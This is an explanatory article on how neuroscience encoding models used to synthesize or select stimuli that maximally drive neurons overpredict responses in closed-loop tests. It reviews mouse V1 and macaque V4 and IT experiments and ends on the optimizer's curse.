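# How surrogate models fail when optimized stimuli leave the natural input distribution

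## Encoding models, optimized stimuli and how they are tested

A surrogate model is a learned model that people search or optimize in place of a real quantity that is hard to measure, called the target. Examples include the reward models that AI developers train to predict what human judges prefer, and the models that neuroscientists use to predict how a neuron or brain region will respond to a picture or sentence. For a single neuron, the target is usually its firing rate, the number of electrical spikes it produces per second.

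Neuroscientists use these models to look for stimuli that provoke extreme responses, a search much older than the models. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat one image after another while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for an edge at a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes this as the classic search for a cell's "preferred stimuli". An animal can look at only some thousands of pictures in a session, but the set of possible pictures is practically endless. With a model of the neuron, experimenters can evaluate a million photographs or compute a new picture, then show the animal only the pictures predicted to provoke the most extreme responses.

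In a closed-loop test, researchers show those pictures to the same brain, or to new subjects, and measure the real response. A surrogate can predict well on inputs like those it was fitted to and poorly on the inputs a search finds. Neuroscientists can check for this directly by counting spikes, which makes their field an unusually good place to study what happens to a learned proxy when someone optimizes it.

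### Building an encoding model

An encoding model is a surrogate that predicts a neuron's or brain region's response from the stimulus. To build one, researchers first record responses to ordinary images, mostly photographs, which make up the model's natural distribution. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) recorded about 50 neurons per session while monkeys viewed around 2,000 different images. The neurons were in V4, a middle stage of the visual system whose neurons respond to edges, curves, textures and colors. Some groups use more images. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) showed monkeys between 7,500 and 15,000 per session.

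Even that is not much data for learning how neurons respond to images. When Cowley and colleagues trained a small network directly on their recordings, it overfitted and explained only about 11% of the variance in the neurons' responses after correction for noise. Researchers usually address this by borrowing features from a convolutional neural network already trained to name the objects in photographs. Layer by layer, this network turns each image into thousands of numbers, which are useful for predicting neurons' responses. Its layers also roughly correspond to stages of the visual system, as Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023) review in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*. Early layers predict the primary visual cortex (V1) well, intermediate layers V4, and late layers the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to faces and whole objects.

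The experimenter freezes the network, picks a layer, and fits a linear readout, which is just a weighted sum:

f̂(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₖaₖ(x)

Here x is the image, aᵢ(x) is the activity of the i-th unit in the chosen layer, and wᵢ is a weight for the neuron in question. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) describes this pairing of a pretrained network with a trainable linear readout as the gold standard for modeling responses to images. A layer often has more units than the experimenter has images, so many different sets of weights fit the recordings equally well, and a good part of that fit is to noise. Ridge regression settles the choice by minimizing

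Σⱼ (yⱼ − f̂(xⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

where yⱼ is the measured response to image j. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is; researchers pick the λ that predicts best on data they have set aside.

The method is nearly the same for human subjects. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes it for functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The framework fits a separate regression for each voxel, and a typical scan has about 100,000 voxels. Each regression includes several copies of every feature at different delays, because the blood responds some seconds after the neurons do.

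Prediction accuracy is how well the model's outputs match measured responses to held-out natural inputs, expressed as a correlation or as the share of variance explained. A neuron's spike count varies each time the same image is shown, and a model that receives only the image cannot predict this variation. Researchers therefore show some images repeatedly and estimate how much of the response variance is repeatable. Suppose the true mean response has variance V across images, each presentation adds noise of variance N, and the experimenter averages n presentations. A perfect model would explain V / (V + N/n) of the variance in the averages. With V = 1, N = 4 and n = 10, that ceiling is about 0.71, so a model with a raw score of 0.50 has a corrected score of 0.50 / 0.71, or about 0.70.

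After a similar noise correction, Cowley and colleagues found that readouts from object-recognition networks explained about 40% of the variance in V4 responses, and a larger model of their own explained about 60%. These scores are respectable, but they were measured on held-out natural images from the same pool as the images used for fitting. They don't show how well the models predict responses to images unlike any photograph.

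### Choosing a picture or making one

An optimized stimulus is an input that researchers select or synthesize because the surrogate predicts an extreme or specified response to it. The standard way to synthesize one is activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced to study units inside artificial networks.

The procedure starts from an image of random noise or from a photograph. The computer runs the image through the model and obtains a predicted response. It then works out the gradient: for every pixel, how much the prediction would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Finally it nudges all the pixels together in the direction that raises the prediction,

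xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∇f̂(xₜ)

where ε is a small step size, and begins again with the altered image. It stops when the prediction passes some threshold or after a fixed number of rounds. Training a neural network involves the same calculus, except that training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone, whereas here the weights stay frozen and the image moves. The end point is at best a local peak. No small change to the image would raise the prediction further, though a quite different image might.

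Optimizing an image with no other restriction often produces what the literature calls rubbish. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that looks like high-frequency speckle to a person but strongly activates a network's "bell pepper" unit. A related problem arises when starting from a photograph, where a slight alteration to a picture of a school bus can lead a network to label it an ostrich. For an image classifier alone, these failures are a curiosity or a security flaw, but an encoding model predicts the responses of a real neuron, so an experiment can test whether that neuron fires for the speckle.

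This is why researchers use naturalness constraints, which keep the search near natural inputs. One can subtract a penalty R(x) from the predicted response, for example for abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. One can also blur the image a little at each step, or limit how far it may drift from the photograph it started as. A stronger constraint uses an image generator, a second network that turns a short code into a realistic picture. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version in which the search adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers instead of the pixels, so it can reach only pictures that the generator can produce. The survey presents these constraints mainly as a way to make the pictures legible to people. In a closed-loop test, they also keep the search closer to the region where the encoding model had data. However, if the image that drives the neuron most strongly lies outside what the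 generator can produce, the search will miss it.

An experimenter can select stimuli without using gradients, by running a large bank of existing images through the model and keeping the ones with the highest predictions. For the same neurons, Karantzas and colleagues both synthesized images from noise and screened 1.2 million photographs. They gave all the images the same overall energy within the part of the visual field the neuron covers, which makes an image less likely to rank highest merely because it has more contrast.

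An image bank may not contain the image that would drive the neuron best, and a photograph of a bird on a branch leaves it unclear whether the neuron responded to the bird or the branch. Synthesis can produce the one feature that matters and leave out the rest, but it can also produce images so unlike the ones the model was fitted to that their predicted advantage may not be real. Cowley and colleagues tested both methods in V4. Photographs that their models picked from a bank of 500,000 drove the neurons about 2.4 times as strongly as randomly chosen images did, and synthesized images drove them about 2.5 times as strongly. The models had predicted the largest responses for the synthesized images, but in the recordings the responses to the two kinds tended to be about equal. Cowley and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models were overconfident outside the natural distribution,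 and they advise against ruling out a simple search through a large bank.

### Three questions for a closed-loop test

Write f(x) for the neuron's true average response to a stimulus x, and f̂(x) for the model's prediction. The experimenter wants a large f and has only f̂ to search, so the search solves

x* = arg max f̂(x), for x in X

where X is whatever the method allows: the images in the bank, the pictures a generator can draw, or everything within a small distance of some photograph. Overprediction is then f̂(x*) − f(x*), the predicted response to the optimized stimulus minus the measured one.

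Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal. Here the measure is f̂, which agrees with f across ordinary photographs but may not agree with it at x*, the stimulus the search chose for its high f̂.

The experiment can be done in two days. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) record from IT on the first day, typically at about ten sites (a site is a recording point that may pick up several neighboring neurons). They fit the model and compute the images overnight, then record the same sites' responses to those images the next day. They can then compare the measured responses with the predicted ones, and a yes-or-no answer about whether the method worked is too coarse a summary of that comparison.

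One test is whether the optimized stimuli evoke higher responses than natural ones. This is the usual headline result, and it depends heavily on which natural stimuli are used for comparison. Exceeding the responses to a few hundred arbitrary photographs is much easier than exceeding the response to the best of half a million, as the V4 comparison above suggests. A second test is whether the model ranks the optimized stimuli correctly, so that those with higher predictions evoke higher responses. A third is whether the responses are as large as predicted, which checks for overprediction.

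These can vary independently. In the invented example below, the best natural image drives a neuron at 60 spikes per second, and each of three models is used to generate three optimized stimuli for that neuron.

| Model | Predicted (spikes/s) | Measured (spikes/s) | Beats the best natural image? | Rank order right? | Size right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 200, 160, 120 | 100, 85, 70 | Yes | Yes | No |
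| Q | 85, 80, 75 | 76, 80, 84 | Yes | No | Roughly |
| R | 55, 48, 41 | 54, 47, 42 | No | Yes | Yes |

Model P overpredicts by 100 spikes per second on its top stimulus, yet its predictions still correlate with the measurements at exactly 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. P is good enough for someone who only wants to drive the neuron hard, but it would badly mislead someone who needs a particular firing rate. Q has an average overprediction of zero but is useless for choosing among its own candidates. R is accurate but fails to beat the photographs, which may simply be because the experimenter allowed only tiny changes to a dull starting picture, in which case the problem is X rather than f̂.

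Model P's pattern is plausible. Gaziv and colleagues found that their model largely ranked different goals correctly by how far the neurons would move toward them, but generally overpredicted the distance. Firing rates can drift between recording sessions, however, so model error may not explain all of the mismatch in absolute numbers.

"Control" refers to how well stimuli made with a surrogate change the real response as intended. The term covers all three questions, so a paper that reports good control may address only one of them.

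### The 2019 experiment in V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) applied this method to recordings from area V4 in three macaques, the same year that another group published closed-loop experiments in mice. The natural images were natural only in a loose sense, as Ren and Bashivan explain in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024). Each of the 640 grayscale images showed a computer-rendered object (a face, a chair, a boat and so on) at a random position, size and pose on an unrelated photographic background. The encoding models used features from AlexNet, an early object-recognition network.

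The images were synthesized either to drive a chosen site as hard as possible ("stretch") or to drive it while keeping the other recorded sites quiet ("one-hot" control). The second goal is harder because neighboring neurons often respond to similar things. The resulting images were full of curves and textures and contained no nameable object. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) reports that they activated the chosen neurons more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic images did, and came closer to the one-hot pattern.

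The method thus beat natural stimuli from the start, but a later reanalysis found that encoding models predicted responses to the synthetic images much less accurately than responses to naturalistic ones. Ren and Bashivan fitted new encoding models to the responses to the naturalistic images and tested how well these predicted the responses to the synthetic ones. With features from ResNet-50, a more recent network, the correlation between predicted and measured responses exceeded 0.6 at 85% of the sites for naturalistic images, but at only 38% for synthetic ones. It fell below 0.4 at none of the sites for naturalistic images and at 40% for synthetic ones. Noisy recordings are unlikely to explain the gap, because the analysis kept only sites whose responses were consistent across repetitions. The choice of ResNet-50 does not explain it either, since typical scores across 38 networks ranged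 from 0.68 to 0.84 on naturalistic images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones.

The images came from a search through AlexNet, but the gap also appears when other networks predict the responses. This suggests that readouts fitted to one kind of picture transfer badly to the other, whichever network supplies the features, rather than that the search exploited AlexNet's particular mistakes. The result is consistent with the success of 2019. To push a neuron past its usual range, a model has to be roughly right about which features excite it. Predicting how a few hundred strange textures will differ in their effect on that neuron is considerably harder. Because these scores are correlations, they also don't measure whether a model predicts the size of the responses correctly.

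## Mouse visual cortex: optimized images that drove their neurons

The other closed-loop experiment of 2019 used mice, and it is one of the clearest cases in which optimizing a surrogate worked. Walker, Sinz and eight colleagues reported it in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They call this kind of closed-loop experiment an "inception loop". A model neuron's "most exciting input" is the image it responds to most strongly.

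They worked in V1, where neuroscientists already thought neurons responded most strongly to Gabor patterns, small patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out at the edges. The optimized images had to drive the neurons more strongly than these patterns did, which was a harder test than a comparison with arbitrary photographs.

### From photographs to optimized images

On the first day, five awake mice each viewed 5,000 different grayscale photographs for half a second each, and another 100 photographs ten times each. The mice carried a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active, and a microscope recorded this glow from more than 2,000 neurons per mouse. This technique, called calcium imaging, estimates each neuron's activity rather than counting its spikes.

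Overnight, the team fitted a convolutional network to the recordings. They trained three layers, shared by all the neurons, from scratch instead of borrowing features from an object-recognition network, and gave each neuron its own readout. Cowley and colleagues saw this kind of direct training overfit badly in V4, where they had about 50 neurons per session. The mouse network probably avoided this because each photograph came with thousands of measured responses, all of which helped train the shared layers. Two small additional networks corrected for where the mouse was looking and for its arousal, which the team judged from its running and pupil size.

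Across all the neurons, the model reached 77.8% of the achievable accuracy. The team estimated the achievable accuracy by checking how well the average of nine of a neuron's ten responses to a repeated photograph predicted the remaining one. The 77.8% is a ratio of correlations, so the model explained about 60% (0.778²) of the variance that a perfect model could explain. The larger V4 model of Cowley and colleagues achieved a close result, so the mouse model was not unusually accurate overall, though it did better on the neurons that the team went on to use.

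Walker and Sinz picked 150 neurons per mouse and computed the most exciting input for each by gradient ascent from random noise. Few of these images looked like Gabor patterns, and many had sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes or irregular dots. Over the following days, the team showed the mouse each of the 150 images 20 times and used a three-dimensional scan of the tissue to find the same neurons again.

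### How the neurons responded

The team compared each neuron's optimized image with four alternatives. The first came from a linear version of the model, the same network with its nonlinear steps removed. The second was the Gabor pattern with the highest predicted response in a fine search over position, size, orientation and stripe width. For the third, the team masked 5,000 new photographs to show only a patch matching the optimized image in size and position, then chose the patch with the highest predicted response. The fourth was the full photograph containing that patch. The comparisons with the Gabor pattern, the patch and the full photograph all come from one mouse.

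| Alternative | Neurons tested | Responded more to the optimized image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's best image | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked natural patch | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Full photograph containing that patch | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The neurons clearly responded more to the optimized images than to the Gabor pattern. The difference was smaller for the masked natural patches. 52 neurons responded significantly more to the optimized image, 11 responded significantly more to the patch, and 87 showed no detectable difference. If every neuron had responded equally to both images, a test at the 5% level would have produced about four significant results in each direction by chance. The optimized images therefore had a real advantage overall, but the model had probably ranked the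 two images wrongly for a few neurons.

Predicted and measured responses to the optimized images had an average correlation of 0.68. Walker and Sinz calculated the correlation for each neuron across all 150 images, using single presentations, so recording noise lowers it. But 149 of those images were made for other neurons, and most of them left the neuron near its resting level. A model can therefore get a high correlation by distinguishing a neuron's own image from the rest, even if it can't rank several strong stimuli. The paper also reports responses in normalized units, and correlation ignores scale, so these results don't show whether the model overpredicted.

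### Constraints on the search

An unrestricted search from random noise would probably have ended in the kind of speckle that Nguyen and colleagues describe, and Walker and Sinz took several steps to prevent this. They trained four copies of the network from different random starting weights and followed the average of their gradients. Suppose the gradient from copy m is

∇f̂ₘ(x) = g + s + eₘ

where g is the gradient of the neuron's true response, s is an error that all the copies share, and eₘ is an error peculiar to copy m. Averaging four copies leaves g and s unchanged. If the individual errors are independent, it cuts their variance to a quarter, so a pattern that excites only one copy has little effect on the image. However, all four copies learned from the same photographs and the same recordings, and averaging does nothing about the mistakes they have in common.

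After every step the team also blurred the image, strongly at first and less as the search went on, so that fine detail could enter only late. They passed the gradient through a low-pass filter before adding it to the image, which damped rapid alternation between neighboring pixels. They chose the filter's strength by looking at the resulting images, so the procedure relied partly on human judgment of what a sensible image looks like. The model's low resolution probably helped too, because images of 64 by 36 pixels leave little room for the fine-grained patterns that fool image classifiers.

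Finally, they adjusted all the optimized images to the same average brightness and contrast, a precaution much like the equal-energy rule of Karantzas and colleagues.

Searches that began from different noise produced much the same image, as did searches using models fitted on different days. The image therefore did not depend on the starting noise, but it could still reflect the shared error s, which would be just as stable across searches.

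### The choice of neurons

The 150 neurons per mouse were a highly selected sample. Walker and Sinz first kept the half of the neurons with the most repeatable responses. From these they took the neurons in the top 30% for prediction accuracy under both the linear and the nonlinear model, and they dropped any too close to another neuron or to the edge of the recorded area. This left between 206 and 346 neurons per mouse, and the team used the 150 for which the nonlinear model most outperformed the linear one. The final 750 neurons make up about 2% of the 37,379 recorded signals, although that total counts many cells more than once because the microscope scanned closely spaced planes.

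This is a sensible way to find out what V1 neurons prefer, and it isn't circular, because the team chose the neurons by their responses to photographs before any optimized image existed. But the success rates apply to neurons for which the surrogate had already passed a demanding check, so they don't show how often the method would work on neurons the model predicts poorly. The last step also biases the comparison against the linear model, because it favors neurons that a linear model describes poorly.

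### Twenty images for one neuron

In February 2026 many of the same researchers published a follow-up with a harder goal. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, wanted to know how much an image can change while a neuron keeps responding strongly. For each neuron they looked for 20 "varied exciting inputs", images as different from one another as possible, each with a predicted response of at least 85% of that to the most exciting input. They did so by minimizing

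L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ minᵢ,ⱼ d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r* is the predicted response to the most exciting input, d is the distance between two images in pixel values, and λ sets the weight given to variety. The first term is zero once the predicted response to every image reaches 85% of r*. The second keeps pushing the two most similar images apart. In one respect this tests a surrogate more severely than searching for a single peak, because the images can spread in any direction that keeps the predicted response high enough, including directions in which the prediction is wrong.

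The images drove the neurons fairly well. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, they evoked on average 75% of the response to the most exciting input, a small but statistically significant shortfall from the 85% required of them in the model. In a separate test on 149 neurons, Ding and colleagues showed ten of the images 20 times each. Only 18.4% of the images fell significantly below the 85% mark, but the test often misses modest shortfalls. After calculating how often it would detect a shortfall of a given size, the team estimated that a typical image evoked between 64% and 73% of the top response. All of these figures are ratios to a measured response, so they would not reveal whether the model overpredicted every image by the same factor.

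The team strengthened this result with two sets of control images. One set altered the most exciting input in random directions, and the other contained natural patches that resembled it. Both sets were closer to the most exciting input, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were, yet the altered images evoked only 55% as much response as the varied ones, and the natural patches 63%. So the model had identified which changes a neuron tolerates, which a search for similar-looking images would not have done.

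For many neurons, the 20 images shared a structure. One part of the neuron's receptive field had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain almost any crop of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested it by building new images with this structure, which evoked 86% as much response as the original varied images. Images with a shifting texture across the whole field evoked only 31% as much.

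The 2026 study also partly addresses the worry about selection. In 13 of the 14 mice in the main experiments, about 79% of neurons met the team's standards for reliability and prediction accuracy. The team usually chose among these for high invariance, but in five mice it chose at random, and the findings held. However, the analysis still included only neurons that the team could find again on a later day and that still responded to photographs in a similar way. In an average session, 56% of the neurons tested met these conditions.

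In a further experiment with three more mice, the team chained two surrogates. They fitted one model to responses to movies, used it to predict responses to about 5,000 photographs, and fitted a second model to those predictions. They then optimized images with the second model, which had never been fitted to measured responses to photographs. The varied images it produced evoked 80% of the response to its most exciting inputs, slightly closer to the target than in the main experiment.

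### The same loop in macaque V4

Willeke and Restivo (2026), with colleagues from some of the same laboratories, applied the method to V4 in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*. They recorded more than 1,200 individual neurons with thin probes and tested 55 of them in the closed loop, all from one monkey. Neurons drift away from this kind of probe, so the team had to record, fit, optimize and test within a day. Their model used features from an adversarially robust network, which is trained so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not alter its output much. In each session they took the six neurons the model predicted best and compared each one's optimized image with the seven best patches from 5,000 photographs, matched in size, position and contrast.

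The optimized images evoked stronger responses than the patches did, but the bank of photographs was a hundredth the size of the one Cowley and colleagues searched, so its best patches were easier to beat. Prediction accuracy did not drop, with an average correlation of 0.61 for both ordinary photographs and closed-loop images. As in the mouse study, the closed-loop figure includes images made or chosen for other neurons, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Predicted firing rates did not always match the measured ones in absolute size, which the team attributes to slow drift in the neurons' overall activity.

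Reviewers of Willeke's paper noted the small closed-loop sample and the lack of discussion of the adversarial training. One also noted that the team had tried only one network architecture, so the optimized images might reflect that network and its training data as much as the neurons. The recordings weaken this objection, because an image that reflected only the network wouldn't be expected to drive the neurons better than the photographs did. But they can't show whether optimizing with another network would have produced a different image that drove the neurons as well or better.

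### Had the images left the natural distribution?

There are good reasons to doubt that the search took the model far from the photographs it learned from, which makes the mouse results less informative about optimization. Among just 5,000 new photographs, Walker and Sinz often found patches that looked strikingly like the optimized images. Ding and colleagues searched more than 40 million natural patches and found some that were closer, pixel by pixel, to a neuron's most exciting input than any of its varied images were.

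The visual resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears. The same model chose the patches and made the optimized images, so both tend to contain whatever that model responds to. The team also gave each patch the outline and contrast of the optimized image, which makes any two pictures look more alike.

Strong natural stimuli were also very rare. According to the 2019 model, only 1.6% of the patches would evoke more than half the response to the optimized image, and only 0.04% more than three quarters. When Ding and colleagues screened 41 million patches with their own model, 0.006% reached the 85% mark, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such patches. The 2019 network was trained on about 4,500 photographs per mouse, so it was extrapolating in the sense that it may have had only one or two examples of each neuron responding near the top of its range.

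The network had to extrapolate the strength of the response much more than the content of the image. Corners, curves and textures are common in photographs. Because the network applies the same filters at every position and for every neuron, it learned from these features even when they fell outside the area that a particular neuron responds to. But photographs rarely contained the right combination of features in the right place. Predicting that familiar features will together produce a strong response is much easier than predicting the response to an image with no natural counterpart, and the blurring and contrast limits mostly prevented the optimization from producing such images. The mouse images are best described as lying at the sparse edge of the natural distribution rather than outside it.

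## Macaque visual cortex: measured gains smaller than predicted

The mouse experiments showed that optimized images can drive neurons more strongly than good alternatives, but their measures could not establish whether the responses were as large as predicted. Two macaque experiments compared predicted and measured responses. The optimized images worked in both, but the model predicted considerably larger responses than the researchers measured.

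Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) studied V4 in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, published in *Nature* after a 2023 preprint. Gaziv and colleagues studied IT, making subtle changes to photographs to push a small group of recording sites toward a chosen pattern of activity.

### Training the V4 models

Cowley and colleagues wanted accurate models small enough to take apart and understand, but they started with a large one. It passed each image through the early and middle layers of ResNet-50, fed the resulting features to 25 small networks trained from different random starting weights, and averaged their predictions. According to the preprint, the data came from 50 recording sessions with three monkeys, and the training sessions covered about 78,000 different images.

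Before many of the sessions, the team chose some of those images by active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines what data to collect next. They trained the ensemble on all the earlier sessions and ran 500,000 photographs through it. The next session included the photographs on which the 25 networks disagreed most. The team also showed "gaudy" images, which are photographs with every pixel's red, green and blue values pushed to either zero or the maximum. This leaves only eight colors and makes the edges very sharp.

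To test whether this helped, they trained one version of the model on active-learning and gaudy images and another on an equal number of randomly chosen photographs. The first version predicted responses to ordinary photographs better, even though it was trained on none of the randomly chosen ones.

The finished ensemble had 60 million parameters, so the team compressed it. They used it to predict each neuron's response to 12 million photographs, then trained a five-layer network to reproduce those predictions, a technique called distillation. Next they removed the filters that contributed least and trained the network again. The compact models, one per neuron, had a median of 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the ensemble. These models explained 55% of the variance in responses to held-out photographs after noise correction, slightly less than the ensemble's 60%.

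By the usual standard of prediction accuracy these were very good models of V4. Cowley and colleagues then optimized images with the compact ones.

### A predicted advantage that did not appear

The team used the compact models to pick the best of 500,000 photographs and to synthesize images from noise. The synthesis involved smoothing and blurring similar to that in the mouse experiments, but the preprint describes no step that equalized contrast.

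The compact models predicted that the 78 neurons would fire an average of 111.7 more spikes per second in response to the synthesized images than to the best photographs. The measured responses to the two kinds of image were about equal, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.84).

Cowley and colleagues summarized the errors with the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − mean)²

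where each term in the sums is one neuron. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the same average response for every neuron gives 0. The compact models scored 0.2 for the best photographs, without any correction for noise. For the synthesized images they scored −26. The squared errors were therefore 27 times as large as they would have been if someone had ignored the models and guessed the average every time. The typical error was about five times the spread of the responses themselves.

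Electrodes shift a little between sessions, so Cowley and colleagues couldn't be sure that they were recording the neuron they had modeled. They paired each recorded neuron with the compact model that best predicted its responses to the session's other images. Some pairings were probably imperfect, and a model of a slightly different neuron will make larger errors. But they used the same pairings for the best photographs, and those predictions were much more accurate, so bad pairings are unlikely to be the main cause of the −26.

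This overconfidence did not surprise Cowley and colleagues, since the search could use every weight in the model and alter every pixel in the image. One possible explanation is that the synthesized images contained patterns that raised the model's prediction but not the neuron's response. Another is that they contained the right features in a stronger form than any photograph does, but the neuron was already firing about as fast as it could. A compact model has no maximum output, so its prediction would keep rising. The tie between synthesized images and photographs fits the second explanation fairly well but doesn't rule out the first. The distinction matters in practice because someone looking for a neuron's preferred image wants one that drives it to its maximum firing rate.

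The method failed outright in one case. The team picked five compact models that seemed to detect dots and tested each matching neuron with a set of photographs and a set of synthesized images. Nine of the ten sets drove their neuron significantly harder than ordinary photographs did. The team attributes the one failure, a set of synthesized images (p = 0.92), to either a shift in the electrodes or an error in the model.

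### Small changes in both directions

The same compact models did better at a task in which the images stayed close to photographs. Cowley and colleagues used gradient steps to change an ordinary photograph slightly, to either raise or lower a neuron's predicted response. They stopped after 50 steps, or sooner if the average change per pixel reached 4% of the full brightness range. They allowed larger changes than studies of image classifiers usually do so that the monkey could see the difference.

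Changes meant to raise the neuron's response raised it by 84% on average, and changes meant to lower it lowered it by 33%. The models had selected both from the many possible ways to alter a photograph by 4%.

In a further test, the team started with a neuron's best photograph and repeatedly blurred the small patch where the model predicted blurring would reduce the response most. This cut the measured response by 46%. Blurring the same number of pixels in randomly chosen patches cut it by only 4%, so the effect depended on which patches were blurred.

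These results explain how the preprint can describe the models as overconfident and also conclude that they accurately capture what V4 neurons prefer. The models identified the features that mattered to each neuron but badly overestimated how strongly it would respond to an image full of those features. The small-change experiments compare responses with those to the unaltered photographs, not with the predicted responses, so they don't show whether staying near a photograph corrected the overprediction. Gaziv and colleagues measured this in IT and found that it did not correct the overprediction there.

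### Moving a group of sites in IT

Gaziv and colleagues tried to add a chosen pattern of activity to a group of sites' existing response to a photograph, which is harder than driving one neuron. The pattern might be "raise site 1 and leave the other sites alone", or "raise sites 2, 5 and 9 equally". They picked a direction in a space with one axis per site and tried to move the group's activity only in that direction.

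They rescaled the recordings to make movements along different axes comparable. After rescaling, each axis had a standard deviation (σ) of 1 across ordinary photographs, and no two axes were correlated. The whole normal range, from weak to strong responses, spans about 4σ.

Let Δ be the change in activity when the altered photograph replaces the original, u the intended direction (a vector of length 1) and n the number of sites. The two measures are

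on-target = Δ · u

off-target = ‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1)

The on-target measure, which the paper calls direction modulation, is how far the activity moved in the intended direction. The off-target measure is the length of the remaining movement divided by √(n − 1), where n is the number of sites. This division keeps larger groups of sites from scoring worse just because their activity can move in more unintended directions.

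For example, suppose we want to raise activity at only the first of three sites. An altered photograph changes their activity by (3, 1, −1). The on-target shift is 3, and the off-target shift is √(1² + 1²)/√2 = 1. A second photograph that changes activity by (3, −1, 1) has the same scores, but the average change over the two photographs is (3, 0, 0), so the off-target shift is zero. Gaziv and colleagues report the off-target measure both for single images and after averaging across images. The averaged version is relevant if later brain areas add up activity over a second or two of looking around.

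They fitted the model to responses to at least 10,000 photographs, using features from an adversarially robust ResNet-50. The model's average noise-corrected accuracy on held-out photographs ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 across six experiments in three monkeys. For each of about 50 new photographs, they then searched for a change to maximize the predicted on-target shift, with a huge penalty if the predicted off-target shift exceeded a budget they set between 0.1σ and 0.5σ. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals.

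One experiment aimed at single sites in a group of seven. The table gives results for three of them.

| Target site | Range over the original photographs (spikes/s) | Average over the altered photographs (spikes/s) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

These are large effects for changes that are barely visible. They also vary. Site 1 fired far above anything the 50 originals had produced, whereas the average for site 3 was a little below its response to the best original. (The rates are high because each site picks up several neurons.)

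Four further experiments each used ten more general directions, which usually involved several sites at once. The on-target shift averaged 2.7σ, which was about 2.6 times the off-target shift for single images and 4.9 times after averaging. In the last experiment, the team treated the MIT logo as a grid of eleven columns and tried to produce each column as a pattern across six sites while the monkey saw a rapid series of crops from snapshots of everyday scenes. The logo was recognizable in the recordings.

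### Too large and too precise

Before the recordings, the model had predicted larger on-target shifts and smaller off-target shifts than were measured. The predicted on-target shifts averaged roughly 4σ to 10σ, depending on the direction. No predicted off-target shift exceeded 0.5σ, but the published averages imply a measured one of about 1.1σ for single images. Noise in the recordings doesn't account for this, because Gaziv and colleagues had already subtracted an estimate of its contribution.

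The model was much better at ranking the directions, but the choice of directions made this easier. There were 637 candidates (10 + 45 + 120 + 210 + 252), one for each way of raising between one and five of ten sites equally. In three of the four experiments, the team tested the eight directions with the largest predicted shifts and the two with the smallest. Even a crude model can usually tell such extremes apart, and two low points well away from eight high ones can produce a strong correlation by themselves. The fourth experiment is a fairer test because it sampled ten directions evenly from the whole ranking. The 2.7σ average also comes largely from directions with large predicted shifts, so the shift might be smaller in a direction chosen for a practical purpose.

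Gaziv and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the overprediction. Each monkey's visual system may have quirks that no single network can capture. The network may be a poor model of any monkey's visual system. Or the network's features may be good enough, but the readout is slightly wrong.

They tested the last possibility in a simulation, replacing the monkey's neurons with units sampled from their own network. This made the features correct by construction, so only the readout could be wrong. They fitted a readout to the simulated responses and optimized images with it, as before. Even with as many images as ImageNet contains (over a million), the ratio of on-target to off-target shift was a fifth of the predicted value. In the monkeys, the measured ratio was 2.6 and the predicted ratio was at most just under 10, so the drop was at most about fourfold. Readout errors are therefore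 large enough to explain all of the lost precision, but the simulation can't show that they did, so the other two explanations remain possible.

A well-fitted readout can still be very wrong about optimized images. A million photographs constrain its weights very well for the combinations of features that occur in photographs. An optimized change to a photograph can produce combinations that rarely occur, and for these a small error in the weights can have a large effect on the prediction.

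### The optimizer's curse

The usual explanation for why both studies' predictions were too high is the optimizer's curse: the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Model error alone doesn't explain this, because a model might be expected to underpredict as often as it overpredicts.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in a 2006 paper. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart (Smith and Winkler 2007, a correction to the 2006 paper). It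 rises with the number of options. With 30 equal options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, and with 500,000 it would be about 4.7.

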